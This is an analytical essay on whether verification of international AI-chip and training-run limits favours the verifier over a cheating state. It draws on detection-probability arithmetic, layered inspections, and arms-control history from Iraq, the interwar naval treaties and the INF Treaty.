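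Ordinary phones and computers are not yet a realistic alternative to AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run spread across separate locations reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

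Research into more efficient algorithms is much harder to detect than a large training run. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger clusters to learn which are worth using. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. That would delay progress, although a government running a secret project would exempt its own researchers.

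Critics in an online discussion with the AI Futures Project disagreed about what to restrict. One feared that researchers would discover an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large data centres useless, and wanted tight controls on publishing AI research. Another replied that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. A third preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thought this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

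Plan A does the reverse. It slows algorithmic progress while the number of monitored chips grows, because a secret project could still get leaked ideas but couldn't get new chips if the tracking works. That seems the better choice for containing hidden sites. Gan's shrinking response window depends on the cheater being able to use its country's growing stock of chips, whereas a secret project under Plan A would have only the chips it hid at the start. But if the agreement collapsed, both governments would have far more chips to race with.

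## Does verification favour the defender?

A state that has hidden enough chips still has to keep its project secret until it is finished. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because the verifier has to detect the project only once, by any of its checks.

### The case for the defender

Weak checks become more effective when repeated. If the verifier has a 5 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any given month, the project's chance of staying hidden for two years is 0.95²⁴, or 29 per cent. The table applies the same monthly risk to secret runs of different sizes, each meant to reach the example cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

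| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the cap | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 95% |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 61% |
| 4,000 | 2 years | 29% |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Under 1% |

A state could shorten the run by using more chips, but a larger site is easier to find, so its monthly risk of detection would probably be above 5 per cent.

The verifier can also add layers of verification. Baker and colleagues outline six, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and spies, each intended to verify compliance by itself once fully developed. If three independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a project, together they have an 87.5 per cent chance. Secretary of State George Shultz reasoned similarly when he testified about the INF Treaty in 1988. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he said (quoted in Harack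 and colleagues), but he judged that the treaty's layers of procedures were effective together.

A silent monitor would expose the cheating, so the state has to keep it sending plausible reports, and may have to do the same with a third party's monitor at the same time. If the state claims that the chips in a secret training run were answering customers, it needs answers that will pass a replay, and generating them would take about as much computing as the work it claims to have done. If it claims the chips were idle, it has to explain why they used so much power.

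The forgery also has to pass future rechecks with better software, and the state can't improve it later because the hashes have fixed the record.

### When layers fail together

The 87.5 per cent figure holds only if the layers are independent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the state has found one flaw that defeats all three, the overall chance of detection falls to 0.7 × 87.5, or 61 per cent. Adding three more layers with the same flaw would raise it only to 69 per cent, and adding any number more could not raise it above 70 per cent. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would raise it to 74 per cent with just the original three layers.

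Some of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe as "largely independent" rely on the same things. Network taps and power sensors would both probably need small trusted clusters to analyse their data. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on staff being willing to talk.

Cankaya's remedy would require the three clusters in the audit room to come from different supply chains and share as little hardware and software design as possible, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already compare the results of redundant computers, but mainly to catch accidental faults. An attacker will look for whatever the computers have in common, which in the audit room could be the power supply or the device that feeds the same data to all three clusters. Cankaya lists the security of both as open questions.

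Repetition has a similar weakness, because a 5 per cent monthly risk of detection adds up only if each month brings a fresh chance of discovery. Suppose there is an even chance that the verifier can never detect the state's method, and that otherwise the monthly risk is 10 per cent. The average risk in the first month is still 5 per cent, but the project's chance of going undetected for two years rises from 29 to 54 per cent.

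### The weakest route

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared work was what the prover says it was, that this work was allowed, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A state that wants to avoid detection will cheat in the way the verifier is least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites and 40 per cent elsewhere, the state will cheat elsewhere and face a 40 per cent chance of detection, even if inspectors raise the rate at declared sites to 99 per cent.

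The 40 per cent figure is only an illustration. Koopmanschap and Barten note that researchers have done little work on active concealment, so there is no good public estimate. Much of the problem lies outside the declared data centres. Scher sorts methods for verifying research limits into four groups, only one of which concerns the use of declared chips. The others are meant to find covert projects, monitor high-risk organisations and stop dangerous technology from spreading.

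Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state won't always choose the route with the lowest risk. Building a hidden data centre is expensive, so a state with spare chips at a declared site might accept a higher risk there. It could also split a violation between routes. If a treaty tolerated 1,000 unaccounted-for chips at declared sites and 1,000 elsewhere, a state could combine them and reach the cap in four years instead of eight. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each route to allow for this.

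A state's ability to choose the weakest route is a more serious objection to the defender's advantage than shared flaws are. Engineers can reduce shared flaws by making the taps and clusters more diverse, but a state with a hidden data centre avoids both.

### Practising on copies

A state that practises in secret on a replica of the verifier's equipment can use the sampling formula to its own advantage. After 300 rehearsals without an alarm, it can be 95 per cent confident that its cheating method triggers an alarm less than 1 per cent of the time.

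A 1 per cent daily risk of detection is too high if the method has to work every day, because it leaves the state only a 5 per cent chance of getting through the 290 days needed for 10,000 chips. For a 90 per cent chance of success, the daily risk would have to be below about 0.04 per cent, and the state would need more than 8,000 rehearsals without detection to be confident that the risk was that low. A computer might run thousands of software tests quickly, but rehearsing against guards and cameras takes much longer. A method that has to work only once, such as replacing a device that then stays in place, needs far fewer rehearsals.

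Cankaya's main reply is open red-teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break the system and publish what they find. A state would then need a flaw that they had all missed. This reply will be more convincing once there is a complete system to attack.

Rehearsal is also less useful if the copy differs from the original in ways the state doesn't know about. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests telling the other side that a sensor exceeds a certain sensitivity, but not by how much. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the equipment transparent and the content of the tests secret. The verifier could also change the tests or the timing of inspections without warning.

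The prover may suspect that a secret test is a way to steal its models. Baker and colleagues answer that the prover can limit the test's output to a pass or a fail, and can stop the test from reading individual model weights. A sensor of unknown sensitivity is harder to accept, because the prover can't be sure what else it picks up.

### Short violations and late discoveries

Repeated chances to detect a violation help the verifier little when the violation is over quickly. If 100,000 chips reach the cap in 29 days, the violator faces a 5 per cent monthly chance of detection only once. Copying a finished model out of a data centre or getting one dangerous answer from it could take much less time.

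How much this matters depends on what a state can do with a brief advantage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for mutual monitoring on the assumption that neither side expects a small, temporary lead to bring lasting dominance. If a lead could be decisive, the country ahead would have little reason to accept monitoring, because it would warn its rival.

Stored records give the verifier more chances to detect a violation after it has ended. If new software has a 20 per cent chance each year of exposing an old violation, the chance of exposure over five years is 67 per cent. That might worry a government that expects to need its rival's cooperation for decades. But the chance is only 20 per cent within the 12-month response window of Gan's main example.

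The prover also has to keep the data, and rechecking old AI work with later tools would mean keeping it for months or years. By comparison, until May 2026 the strictest level of an American rule on government network security required agencies to keep full copies of their traffic for 72 hours. The hashes would have to remain secure for as long as the records were kept, because if someone broke the hash function, a state might be able to replace an incriminating record with a harmless one with the same hash.

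### Proving that nothing is there

An honest state has the opposite problem from a cheater, because it has to show that something doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. It has no comparable way to prove that it lacks either.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden site, and its search would find such a site 40 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, there is still a 13 per cent chance that the site exists. Three such searches that find nothing bring this down to 5 per cent, but only if they are independent, for example because they use different methods. A single search that would find 95 per cent of hidden sites would, if it found nothing, reduce the chance from 20 per cent to about 1 per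 cent.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope. They start with declared sites and objects, where there is something definite to check. They look for omissions and contradictions in the declarations. And because inputs such as chips are limited, they account for as many as they can, which leaves fewer that could be used for something else. Accounting for chips narrows the problem a great deal, but missing 1 per cent of the world's stock would still leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. A state might also make chips in secret, though this would take engineers and money away from its known factories.

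After 1991, the UN placed the burden of proof on Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to make full declarations, and inspectors had to verify them and report to the Security Council. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but this didn't reassure the United States. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well that American intelligence agencies were not surprised to find no direct evidence, and they presumed that the programmes continued.

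### When checks reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often both gain by agreeing to stop, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the access needed to reassure a rival may also help that rival win a war or an arms race. In their view, fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state could let inspectors see everything.

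In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each period an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and success is obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the monitors detect it with probability p. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement if:

(λ + p × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what the two states jointly save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the state can lose in rewards by cheating, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

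Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success per period, p must be at least 16 per cent. If the state can arm twice as fast, p must be at least 44 per cent.

The model also sets an upper limit on monitoring. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some point it would rather use this information than keep the agreement. If that limit were 30 per cent in this example, the two states could reach an agreement in the first case but not in the second. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states may arm.

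If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, p would have no upper limit, and the states could always reach an agreement by raising it far enough, however great the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that near-perfect monitoring is possible and costs little compared with an arms race. Coe and Vaynman defend the assumption by pointing out that Iraq could have been covered with inspectors for much less than the cost of the war. The assumption is more doubtful for countries as large as the United States and China, and in Gan's model the cost of monitoring ends the agreement.

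### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In Iraq, convincing inspections had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and his Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes and protect Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

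Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers another explanation. Both admitting more about past weapons work and continuing to deny it made sanctions less likely to end. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their subordinates. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Inspections that protected Saddam's secrets would have solved the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but Braut-Hegghammer's dilemma would have remained until Iraq had reason to believe that honesty would end the sanctions.

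Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them without inspections. Checking armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them partly because they would have seen how low its military stocks were. Coe and Vaynman's account relies on what governments believed at the time. Some of those beliefs were too optimistic, since most of Japan's violations of the naval limits went undetected.

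The Cold War cases show that the two sides can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. Talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation, SALT I, succeeded after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the INF Treaty would ban. In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. In the second round, the two sides agreed to much narrower access, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

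The Soviet leadership had also changed by then, and it concluded that its military was exaggerating the danger of inspections. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's later book on political change and arms control argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make agreements possible.

### The same trade-off in data centres

An audit room that releases only a yes or a no follows the example of the INF sensor. The equipment itself could still let a spy in, a danger that *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also stresses. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could do the monitoring and report only whether the state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep out spies.

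Military chips are harder to deal with because a list of their locations could serve as a target list. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. They also describe specialised hardware that would let a verifier monitor chips closely without learning exactly where they are. Baker and colleagues are less worried about disclosing locations, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

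None of this helps much with undeclared chips. To rule out a hidden cluster, inspectors might have to search military bases and intelligence agencies. States would therefore find stronger checks hardest to accept for undeclared chips, where detection is already weakest. Satellites and spies are especially valuable here because they don't need the host's permission.

### Leaving openly

A state can also break an agreement openly, and in Coe and Vaynman's model it may expel the inspectors before arming. Its rival can respond at once, but without the access that inspections gave it. Better sensors can't prevent this, because the rival already knows about the break. Russia's suspension of New START was such a break, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other treaties that had already been abandoned, covering intermediate-range missiles,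 observation flights and conventional forces in Europe.

An open break could be very fast in AI, because a state could use all of its declared chips. A million H100-equivalents would reach the example cap in about three days. Verification still does some good, because it forces a state that wants to use those chips to do so openly, but three days' warning is useful only to a rival that is ready to act.

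In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but not why it should keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. Friedman cites Plan A's own estimate of about a 48 per cent chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. One of the plan's safeguards is to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them if the deal broke down. This would give each side more to lose by leaving, but Friedman warns that it could also tempt a government to seize or attack the data centres during a false alarm.

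### When does the defender have the advantage?

The verifier has the advantage over a secret cheater if the violation has to continue for a long time and each check brings a new chance of catching it. The verifier must also watch every route to cheating well enough that none is safe, and detect the cheating early enough that a response can still hurt the cheater. Both states must keep allowing the checks, which they will do only if the checks reveal little beyond whether a state is complying and neither state expects to gain more by leaving the agreement.

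Even then, the advantage doesn't require near-certain detection. If a two-year project runs a 5 per cent risk of discovery each month, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the state has a method that defeats every check, the verifier still has about a 50 per cent chance of finding the project. That is enough to deter a state that would lose its gains if caught and for which the harm from exposure would be as large as the benefit from success.

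For a 29-day run under the same assumptions, the chance of detection is about 3 per cent, and the loss would have to be about 29 times the gain to deter the state. The parties can improve the verifier's odds without better sensors by limiting how many chips a state could divert at once, because the same run would then take longer and the verifier would have more chances to find it.
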